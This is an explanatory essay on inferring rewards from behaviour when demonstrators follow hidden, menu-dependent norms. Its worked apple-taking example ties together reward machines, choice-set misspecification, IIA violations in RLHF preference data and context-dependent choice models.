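A rule is harder to learn when nobody has stated it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm that infers the reward machine from behaviour. The algorithm is given the events that might matter, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The algorithm looks for the smallest machine that satisfies every constraint of this kind. It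 cannot distinguish between machines that would produce the same behaviour.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, also drops the assumption that the learner knows the relevant events. In principle, this answers the objection that nobody knows which bit to store. The learner still needs an upper limit on the number of nodes, and it needs to know how the demonstrator would act after every history up to a certain length. The number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes is always long enough.

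For the consent task, that is 6 × 2² = 24 steps. Any of the six states can follow any other, so there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ histories of that length. Much shorter histories may be enough in practice, and the researchers also describe a version that requires only selected continuations. But they demonstrate their method on small grid worlds. *FORM* (2025) warns that learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of nodes or events grows.

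To tell some rules apart, the learner also has to see the demonstrator make a mistake. If the demonstrator never does, "follow the last signal" and "repeat your last action unless you get a signal" lead to identical choices, and the smallest machine that fits them has a single node. But suppose the demonstrator gives care by accident after a refusal, then stops at the next step without a new signal. The learner can then infer that the demonstrator remembers the refusal. Shehab and colleagues assume a demonstrator whose choices are partly random, so such mistakes occur. With a very careful human demonstrator, the learner might wait a long time to see one.

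Reward machines have limits too. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that the usual kind outputs a definite number as its reward, so it cannot represent noisy rewards. The paper uses machines that output probability distributions instead. A finite machine also cannot keep an unlimited count, which someone might need in order to return exactly as many favours as they had received. And since only events change the machine's state, an unchosen option can affect the reward only if the events include facts about the menu, such as "this is the last apple" or "there is a way back".

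## What does a standard learner infer from a menu-dependent demonstrator?

A learner that assumes a fixed reward will still infer one even when no fixed reward fits the choices. It concludes that the apple guest dislikes apples if the bowl usually held a single apple, and likes them if the bowl rarely did.

### Fitting one value to the apple guest

Suppose the guest always refuses the last apple and always takes one of two. The learner uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, sets the reward for taking nothing at 0, and gives every apple the same unknown reward a. It therefore expects the guest to take a lone apple with probability eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ), and to take one of two apples with probability 2eᵃ/(1 + 2eᵃ). If the data contain N₁ one-apple menus and N₂ two-apple menus, the log-likelihood of the guest's choices is

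L(a) = −N₁ log(1 + eᵃ) + N₂ log(2eᵃ/(1 + 2eᵃ)).

Each refusal favours a lower a, and each apple taken favours a higher one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

N₁ eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ) + N₂ 2eᵃ/(1 + 2eᵃ) = N₂.

The left side is the number of apples the model expects the guest to take, and the right side is the number the guest took. The best fit therefore gets the total right but spreads it over the wrong menus. With equal numbers of each menu, the equation reduces to 2e²ᵃ = 1, so a = −½ log 2, or about −0.35. Other mixtures give very different values:

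| Share of one-apple menus | Best-fitting a | Predicted chance of taking the last apple | Predicted chance of taking one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.59 | 83% | 91% |
| 50% | −0.35 | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | −2.29 | 9% | 17% |
| What the guest does | – | 0% | 100% |

The guest behaves identically in all three rows, but the fitted value changes sign when 40% of the menus have one apple. Whether the guest seems to like apples therefore depends on how often the host puts just one apple in the bowl.

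A robot that served the guest according to this reward would take an apple whenever a was positive, so no value of a makes it act correctly both when the bowl is full and when one apple is left. If it learned a by watching the guest at well-stocked tables, it would take the last apple on the guest's behalf, and if it learned a at sparse tables, it would never bring an apple, even from a full bowl.

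More data makes the learner more confident but not more accurate. After 1,000 menus, 500 of each kind, the standard error of *a* is about 0.06, so the learner is almost certain that the guest dislikes apples. Adjusting β doesn't help either, because the predictions depend only on β times *a*.

The learner also models a strict rule as random behavior. In the middle row, it gives each of the guest's actual choices a probability of 59%, although the guest follows the rule every time. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure. An expert knows which of two doors hides a tiger and always opens the other, but an imitator without that information models the expert as picking a door at random.

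### When the learner assumes the wrong menu

We can also describe the learner's error as a mistake about which options the guest was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

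They classify such errors by two features. The first is whether the learner's assumed menu omits options the demonstrator considered, adds options the demonstrator did not consider, or does both. The second is whether the best option on either menu was really available to the demonstrator.

Simulations compared the resulting errors for demonstrators crossing four 20-by-20 grids. Reaching the far corner was worth 2, and the demonstrator also cared about avoiding lava and about the number of steps. The learner did not know the weights on these two concerns. The demonstrator picked the best route on its own menu, and the learner interpreted that route as a choice from a different menu. Regret measures how much true reward the learner loses by acting on what it inferred with the wrong menu instead of the right one. It is negative if the wrong menu leads to better behaviour.

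| Label | Was the best option available to the demonstrator? | The learner's menu | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most wrong menus did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few very bad runs. Each class had 24 runs, and the worst run in the bottom row had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that row's average.

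Freedman and colleagues explain how such a bad result can happen. In one case, the demonstrator had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative that the learner assumed was available was shorter and had even less lava. The learner therefore inferred that the demonstrator wanted a long walk through lava, which was the opposite of the truth.

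They also tested a more natural error in a fifth grid. The demonstrator took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so it considered only routes that ended there. The learner also considered a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. When the demonstrator took a long route through some lava, the learner treated the safer route as one the demonstrator had rejected. The learner therefore formed a badly wrong belief about the reward, and the regret was 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

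### When errors about the menu cancel out

The average regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Freedman and colleagues prove that this follows from a symmetry. Suppose the demonstrator would make the same choice from either of two menus, but has the first while the learner wrongly assumes the second. The regret is the reward from interpreting the choice with the first menu, minus the reward from interpreting it with the second. Swapping the menus reverses the subtraction, so the regret changes sign. If both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

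This result offers little reassurance when the demonstrator follows norms. A norm only removes options, so a learner that ignores it always assumes a menu that is too large, never too small. The theorem also requires the demonstrator to make the same choice from both menus, but a norm that forbids the demonstrator's favourite option changes the choice.

### How a hidden norm resembles a wrong menu

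When only one apple is left, the admissible set for a guest who never takes the last apple contains only "take nothing". The learner assumes the guest is choosing from {nothing, apple}, so it treats the apple as rejected when the guest was not free to take it. A learner that accounted for the norm would use only the two-apple menus, so its estimate of a would keep rising as the guest kept taking apples, limited only by its prior.

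The harm from this error depends on whether the norm forbids something the guest wants. If the guest hates pears, a norm against taking the last pear doesn't change the choice, and the learner is right to infer that the guest dislikes pears. This is an A2 error, which was harmless on average in the simulations. If the guest loves apples, a norm against taking the last apple removes the best option, and the result is a B2 error.

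B2 errors did less damage than B3 errors in the simulations because some of what the learner inferred was still correct. If the demonstrator has at least two options and the learner's menu includes them, the chosen option is better than at least one alternative on that menu. This doesn't help with the apple guest, whose only admissible option is to take nothing. For a guest who likes apples, that is the worst option on the learner's menu, so each refusal moves the learner's belief directly away from the truth.

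Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers give the learner a large menu when in doubt, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. This advice makes sense when the main risk is leaving out an option the demonstrator had. It doesn't help with a hidden norm, because the learner's menu is already too large.

They also point out that a choice outside the learner's menu is an obvious warning, after which a robot should switch to some safe behaviour. A hidden norm never triggers this warning, because everything the guest chooses is on the learner's menu. The learner could notice that it predicts poorly on both menus, but it could not tell from this whether the guest is following a norm or has unusual tastes.

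The comparison is imperfect because the shopper never saw the cheaper peanuts, while the guest saw the apple and might have taken it if hungry enough. If the norm can give way, a learner can infer from the refusal that the apple was not worth breaking the norm for. The simulations used mostly random menus on small grids, so their averages do not show how often real norms would cause serious errors.

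### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward under which its model exactly reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. They check whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, in a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

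- A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice finds the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones.
- The same learner gets the whole ranking of policies right only if the demonstrator also follows the Boltzmann formula. The learner may be wrong about β, but about nothing else.
- A learner that uses maximum causal entropy gets the whole ranking right only if its one error is the weight the demonstrator gives to randomness.
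- A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error at all.

Under the condition on the most likely action, a context effect changes which option the learner ranks first only if it changes which option is most likely to be chosen. Suppose a customer prefers the good beer, and a decoy raises the chance that they buy the cheap one from 30% to 40%. The good beer is still the most likely choice, so the learner still ranks it first. If the decoy instead raises the chance from 45% to 55%, the learner ranks the cheap beer first.

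A learner that passes this test can still choose wrongly when the menu changes. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but the demonstrator chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The learner correctly ranks A first, but it also infers that C's reward is higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1. If A sells out, a robot using the inferred rewards will bring C instead of B.

These theorems don't cover the apple guest if the learner gives apples a single value. Skalse and Abate require the demonstrator's behaviour to be possible under the learner's model, and no value of *a* makes the guest's behaviour possible. The learner can only choose the value that best fits the guest's choices overall, so its answer depends on the mix of menus.

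A learner that records the number of apples in the state can fit the guest's choices. It also passes the test for finding the right reward if the true reward includes politeness as well as the taste of apples. If the true reward includes only taste, the learner fails, because the guest's usual action at a one-apple bowl is not optimal.

### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

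Models of human choice are always somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but they also found conditions under which the reward error stays small.

Their negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close as desired to the learner's model in every state, but from whom the learner infers a very wrong reward. In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner is given a single pick. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula, except that numbers in a tiny interval around this pick are a billion times more likely than under the formula. If the interval is narrow enough, the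 overall distribution barely changes. But the learner attributes the pick to the reward, when it came from the increased probability in that interval.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to coincide with exactly the actions in the data. Their positive result rules it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, the probability of an action may rise and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise again. With θ* as the true reward parameters and θ̃ as the inferred ones, they prove that

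expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

Here c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the learner's model, given the true reward, predicts the demonstrator's choices. The average is over the states the demonstrator visits, so an error in a rarely visited state has little effect on it.

Strictly, this guarantee does not cover the apple guest. Its condition requires the log-probability of refusing to curve as the apple's value changes, but the guest is certain to refuse the last apple whatever an apple is worth, so the log-probability is flat. The learner's error still grows with the average divergence in this example. Suppose the guest values an apple at 2. When 10%, 50% and 90% of menus have one apple, the average divergence is 0.27, 1.10 and 1.92, and the learner underestimates the apple's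 value by 0.41, 2.35 and 4.29. The learner's model is badly wrong wherever the norm applies, so the size of the learner's error depends on how often it applies.

Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the position of the landing pad. This is encouraging for learning from people who make errors of skill, but the experiment did not vary the options or include norms.

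Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for leaving open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a large difference without changing any preference. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 differ only slightly but imply opposite preferences.

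Their own measure ignores scale and compares how two rewards rank policies. By this measure, no continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann formula, guarantees that a small change in the observed behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward. When someone is nearly indifferent between two options, a small change in how often they choose each one can reverse the inferred preference. For example, with β = 1, someone who values an option at +0.01 and the alternative at 0 chooses that option 50.25% of the time. If they value it at −0.01, they choose it 49.75% of the time.

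That reversal counts as a very large error on their measure, but it does very little harm to someone who hardly cares about the choice. The theorem is better evidence that no general guarantee exists than that learners will usually make harmful mistakes.

More worryingly, Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead to a large error in the reward. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct optimal policies.

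Large amounts that nearly cancel out can produce such an error. Suppose someone is indifferent to paying 900 now and receiving 1,000 at the next step, because their discount factor is 0.9. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that the later reward is about 989. With the person's real discount factor, a reward of 989 makes the deal worth about −10 instead of 0.

Skalse and Abate later showed that even if a learner has the right model, the reward it infers may stop being accurate when the discount factor or the effects of actions change. Limiting which rewards the learner considers can avoid some of these problems, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. For the apple guest, the limit itself causes the problem, because a single value per apple cannot represent what the guest is doing.

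### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly.

Suppose A is worth either 1 or 2, and B is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always chooses A, so their choices don't reveal which value is correct. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so a learner that sees enough choices can tell the two values apart.

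Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. For every kind except one based on loss aversion, at least one setting made the reward easier to infer than from a fully rational demonstrator. They found the same in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which made their priorities easier to identify.

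Norms can reveal more in the same way. The mango lover takes the last mango despite a penalty of 3, so a learner that knows the penalty can infer that the mango is worth more than 3 to them. The same choice by a guest without the norm would show only that the mango was worth more than nothing. But a norm that is never broken hides information, as the one-apple menus do.

The benefit depends on having the right model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically irrational demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away to consider. The learner inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the larger one. Assuming the right kind of irrationality was often enough to avoid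 this problem, even when the learner had its strength wrong. These results all come from simulations in which the experimenters knew the true reward, whereas the true reward is unknown for real people.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's choices can also change because the demonstrator is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. A system that assumed the early choices reflected fixed preferences would misjudge this person's tastes.

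They first assume only that the demonstrator's average loss, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best but cannot in general learn how much better it is. For example, someone who settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether they like them slightly more than comedies or far more. If the demonstrator instead gradually approaches Boltzmann-rational choice, how often they choose each action reflects how much better one is than another, and the researchers prove that an observer can use these frequencies to estimate the reward.

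With the weaker assumption, the observer can do well by predicting that the demonstrator will repeat whatever they last did in the same state. If the state records the number of apples, this method predicts the apple guest perfectly once the observer has seen one menu of each kind. But it doesn't infer how much the guest likes apples, and it can't predict what the guest will do when the host first offers pears, because there is no earlier choice to repeat.

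## Does the problem reach the comparisons used to train language models?

Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of responses. They fit a reward to these comparisons with the Boltzmann formula, which assumes IIA. The assumption is mostly harmless when people compare two responses at a time, but when they choose from a longer list, it can make the fitted reward favour the kind of response that most of them like less.

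### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives any response a score r. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for a menu of two with β = 1.

Developers then tune the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

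Comparisons of two responses cannot contradict IIA directly, because a change in the odds between A and B can only show up if annotators also see A and B on a longer menu. Pairs can still test whether odds multiply, as the formula implies. If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 4 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs as the typical data, and developers often split rankings of longer lists into pairs.

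### An experiment with longer lists

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when annotators choose from four responses instead of two. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and collected answers from two older OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 tended to add information. The two training sets had 800 queries each. In one, each query had one response from each model. In the other, each query had one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses.

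GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions that called for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time from each kind of menu.

The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's response higher, and it correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. The model trained on menus of four tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher, and its accuracy on new pairs was below 50%, worse than chance.

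A short calculation explains the reversal. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers informative responses and splits its choices evenly among the three on the menu. Each informative response then gets p/3 of the choices, and the concise one gets 1 − p. The fit matches these shares by setting

r(concise) − r(informative) = log(3(1 − p)/p).

This is positive whenever p is below 75%. At p = 0.7, the concise response gets 30% of the choices and each informative one gets 23.3%, so the concise response scores higher by log(9/7), or about 0.25. The error grows with the number of near-duplicates:

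| Informative responses on the menu | Share choosing each of them | Share choosing the concise one | Fitted model's forecast for the concise one in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 46% |
| 3 | 23% | 30% | 56% |
| 9 | 8% | 30% | 79% |

Xu and colleagues reverse the direction of the effect in their illustration. They write that if the concise response gets 2/5 of choices from a pair, IIA implies that its share rises to 2/3 when there are three informative responses. Under IIA, the share would fall to 2/11. The fitted model would predict 2/3 for a pair if the concise response had won 2/5 of choices from the menu of four.

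They also prove a more general result for a simple setting with two kinds of response, where the original chatbot writes the menus. The reward favours the less popular kind if, on menus containing both kinds, the popular kind makes up a smaller share of the choices than of the responses. If the chatbot already writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each menu has four responses, this happens when fewer than about 66% of annotators prefer that kind. A chatbot that already writes mostly what people like is therefore more prone to this error.

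Tuning can magnify a small error in the reward. If the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot is weak enough that tuning multiplies rewards by 10, a reward gap of 0.25 makes the odds of a concise response about 12 times higher than in the original.

### Does splitting lists into pairs help?

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from longer lists into pairs. Whether this works depends on what the annotators report. Suppose they pick only their favourite of the four responses, and the developer records it as beating each of the other three. An annotator who prefers informative responses then adds one win over the concise response, while one who prefers concise responses adds three wins over informative ones. At p = 0.7, each query yields an average of 0.7 wins for informative responses and 0.9 for the concise one. The fitted model's forecast is the same 56%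 as before.

If annotators rank all four responses, each one who prefers informative responses supplies three wins over the concise response instead of one. The totals become 2.1 wins against the concise response and 0.9 for it, and the forecast for the concise response is 30%, which is correct.

Longer lists can also distinguish divided annotators from indifferent ones, which pairs cannot do. If half of annotators prefer concise responses and half prefer informative ones, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. But on a menu with one concise and two informative responses, the divided group splits 50–25–25 and the indifferent group splits evenly. Halpern and colleagues describe a result that asking for the best of three responses can, under suitable conditions, identify the mix of tastes almost completely. A learner can use this information only if it drops the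 IIA assumption.

### Methods that fail even with pairs

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization tunes the chatbot directly on the choices, and Xu and colleagues prove that it produces the same reversal when menus have three or more responses. They also study two methods that can fail with ordinary pairs of responses.

Inclusive learning is meant to produce a chatbot whose responses reflect the range of people's tastes. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of writing it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. Ignoring the penalty for drift, training makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. If each idea has 10 wordings, the chatbot expresses the popular one 60% of the time, as intended. If the popular idea has 10 wordings and the other has 100,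 the popular one's share falls to 15/(15 + 100), or 13%.

Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which also compares the chatbot's probabilities of writing the two responses. They expect both methods to favour long responses, because there are more ways to word a long response than a short one. They have not tested this expectation, since their experiment with real text covered only reward models.

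### Different tastes or a changing ranking?

In this explanation of the experiment, some annotators prefer concise responses and others prefer informative ones, but nobody's ranking depends on the menu. The odds change because people with different tastes choose from menus that contain near-duplicates, as in the similarity effect with the beers. A random utility model with two types of annotator can therefore fit the choices.

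That model would not help if one person's preference between two responses reversed when a third appeared. To test for this, researchers need to show the same annotator more than one menu. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests a language model acting as a judge by comparing its preference between A and B on the menus {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, keeping A and B in the same positions.

Other recent tests with models have mostly found similarity effects. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered study of a model called Jev, which had to categorize pieces of text. On a set of banking queries, adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5–6% for other added options. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%, whereas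 an attraction effect would have lowered them.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested four models as judges of three chatbot answers and found a similarity effect on average. Within individual prompts, the effect was positive for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 nano, but the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative and could have been due to chance.

These results may not apply to human annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people may construct a preference when asked for one, particularly on ambiguous or value-laden questions, and cites older evidence that order and irrelevant alternatives affect choices. This makes menu dependence plausible among annotators, but the argument relies on studies of other kinds of choice. Attraction effects were also less reliable when options were not described with numbers, and annotators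 mostly read text.

### The other condition called IIA

Xu and colleagues say that RLHF assumes IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, say that RLHF violates it. Both claims can be right because Maura-Rivero and colleagues use "IIA" to mean Arrow's condition on how a group combines its members' rankings.

In their example, five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If people compare only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green to the comparisons changes nobody's ranking of red and blue, so under Arrow's condition blue should still win. But RLHF then favours red.

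The reversal follows from a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, the standard fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Red gets two votes against blue and five against green, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each, for a total of six. Red therefore gets the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do.

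Luce's condition still holds between red and blue in this example. If all five people chose their favourite from the full menu, blue would get three votes and red two, the same odds as without green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing responses by a maximal lottery instead of by highest reward. A maximal lottery is a random mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in majority comparisons. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the lottery always picks blue. They trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons for each case. The RLHF version switched from blue to red when the data included green, while the maximal-lottery version kept choosing blue. When majority preferences formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery version chose each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF version settled on one colour.

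Maximal lotteries combine different people's rankings, but they use only choices between two responses, so they do not show whether anyone would choose differently from a longer menu. Halpern and colleagues also note that adding an almost exact copy of a response can change a maximal lottery, although adding an exact copy does not.

Near-duplicates also affect the standard fit to pairs. If the data contained three near-identical greens instead of one, red's lead over blue would grow from 7–6 to 17–12. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a response similar to an existing one should barely change the fitted reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the fit that achieves this by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone must still decide how to measure similarity.

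### Annotators who follow guidelines

Annotators may also follow norms, because developers tell them what to look for. In a public dataset from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, half the labels record which response is more helpful and honest, and half record which is more harmless. An annotator who would enjoy reading a harmful answer may still choose the refusal when told to pick the more harmless response, so the label records a judgement under a rule and not necessarily what the annotator wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise applied alignment methods for confusing such judgements with people's preferences all things considered.

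Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's instructions, identity and passing errors. To measure the effect of mixing instructions, they trained reward models on each half of the Anthropic data and on both halves together. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

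| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In the combined model, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends partly on how many labels of each kind are in the data. Similarly, the apple guest's inferred taste depended on the mix of menus.

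Siththaranjan and colleagues address the problem by learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that does well under one instruction and badly under the other gets a wide range. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, the best version scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs and matched 66.2% of the helpfulness labels. The method does not require knowing which instruction produced each label, which is useful when annotators interpret the same guideline differently. But judging by the bottom of the range adds a preference for caution that the labels do not justify.

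When developers know the instruction, they can give it to the reward model as an input, so that each instruction has its own fixed reward. This may not be enough if the guideline depends on the menu. Suppose annotators see three responses to a dangerous request: a refusal, a cautious outline and a full recipe. Under one possible guideline, they discard dangerous responses and choose the most helpful of the rest. Under another, they choose the most helpful response unless it is dangerous, in which case they choose the safest.

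If annotators see two responses at a time, they give the same labels under both guidelines. They prefer the outline to the refusal, and either of those to the recipe. If they see all three at once, annotators who discard dangerous responses choose the outline, while those who fall back on the safest response choose the refusal. A reward fitted to the pairwise labels would rank the outline first under either guideline.

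## Can a learner model the influence of the menu directly?

A learner can estimate how much the other options on a menu raise or lower an option's utility, instead of assuming that the utility is the same on every menu. Such models predict people's travel choices better than the Boltzmann formula with fixed utilities. However, they need data from varied menus, and their utilities are hard to plan with because choices don't show how a utility on one menu compares with a utility on another.

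### Splitting a utility into parts

Let u(x | C) be the utility of option x on menu C, and use it in the Boltzmann formula in place of a fixed reward. If these utilities can take any values, the model fits any positive choice probabilities. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, start from a way of splitting each utility into parts:

u(x | C) = v(x) + Σ v(x | y) + Σ v(x | y, z) + …

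The first term is the option's own utility. The first sum adds the effect of each of the menu's other options, and the second adds the joint effect of each pair of them, beyond their separate effects. The series continues up to the joint effect of all the other options.

Keeping only the first term gives the ordinary model with a fixed reward. With ten options, that model has 9 free parameters. The total rises to 89 after adding the effects of single options, 404 after also adding the joint effects of pairs, and 4,097 with every term included.

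Seshadri and colleagues stop after the effects of single options, which they call pairwise effects because each involves two options. In their context-dependent model,

P(x | C) = exp(U(x, C)) / Σ exp(U(y, C)), with U(x, C) = Σ u(x, z).

The sum in U(x, C) runs over every other option z on the menu, and u(x, z) is how much z raises or lowers the utility of x. The formula needs no separate term for an option's own utility, because it can represent a popular option as one that lowers the utility of every option it appears with. The model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters for n options, and it can violate both IIA and regularity.

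### The apple guest in the pairwise model

Suppose having "nothing" on the menu lowers an apple's utility by 3, a second apple raises it by 6, and apples don't affect the utility of taking nothing, which stays at 0. When one apple is left, its utility is −3, so the model predicts that the guest takes it e⁻³/(1 + e⁻³) = 5% of the time. When there are two, each has a utility of −3 + 6 = 3, and the guest takes one of them 2e³/(1 + 2e³) = 98% of the time. No fixed utility for an apple could come close to both figures.

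The model fits the guest's choices, but it learns parameters specific to apples rather than the rule the guest follows. It has separate parameters for how the options "nothing" and a second pear affect the choice of a pear. A learner that has seen the guest only with apples has no data on these parameters, so it can't predict whether the guest will take the last pear.

The model can also mispredict choices from a fuller basket, because it adds 6 to an apple's utility for every other apple, while the guest cares only whether there is another one. Suppose pears work the same way and the two fruits don't affect each other, but the guest likes pears slightly more, so a pear starts at −2 instead of −3. From a basket of two pears and five apples, the guest would take a pear. The model gives each pear a utility of −2 + 6 = 4 and each apple a utility of −3 + 4 × 6 = 21, so it predicts an apple almost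 every time.

### Learning from descriptions of the options

A learner could apply the rule to pears if it knew what pairs of fruit have in common. If the effect of one option on another depended on whether they were the same kind of fruit, a single number could describe the effect for apples, pears and mangoes. Neural models can learn such effects because they take a description of each option as input.

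Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, proposed two designs. The first, "first evaluate then aggregate" (FETA), gives each option a score of its own and adds the average of its pairwise effects:

U(x, C) = U₀(x) + average of U₁(x, y) over the other options y.

Neural networks learn both U₀ and U₁. The second design, "first aggregate then evaluate" (FATE), averages learned descriptions of all the options, then scores each option against that average. FATE can capture joint effects of several options. Its prediction time grows in proportion to the size of the menu, while FETA's grows with the square of that size because FETA compares every pair of options.

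Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier had introduced both designs for ranking problems a year earlier, in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018). They also proved that interactions among all the options are enough to produce every possible way of ranking every menu. With no interactions, the ranking of the full set determines the ranking of every smaller menu.

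One of Pfannschmidt and colleagues' 2019 tests closely resembles the apple norm. Each menu consisted of images of handwritten digits, and the correct choices were the digits that appeared only once. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong picks and missed ones. FATE scored 0.973 and FETA 0.963. Methods that scored each image separately got 0.562, the same as choosing every image.

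A network can therefore learn to recognise "the only one of its kind" from examples of choices. But there are only ten digits, so the test doesn't show whether a network that learned this from apples and pears would apply it to mangoes.

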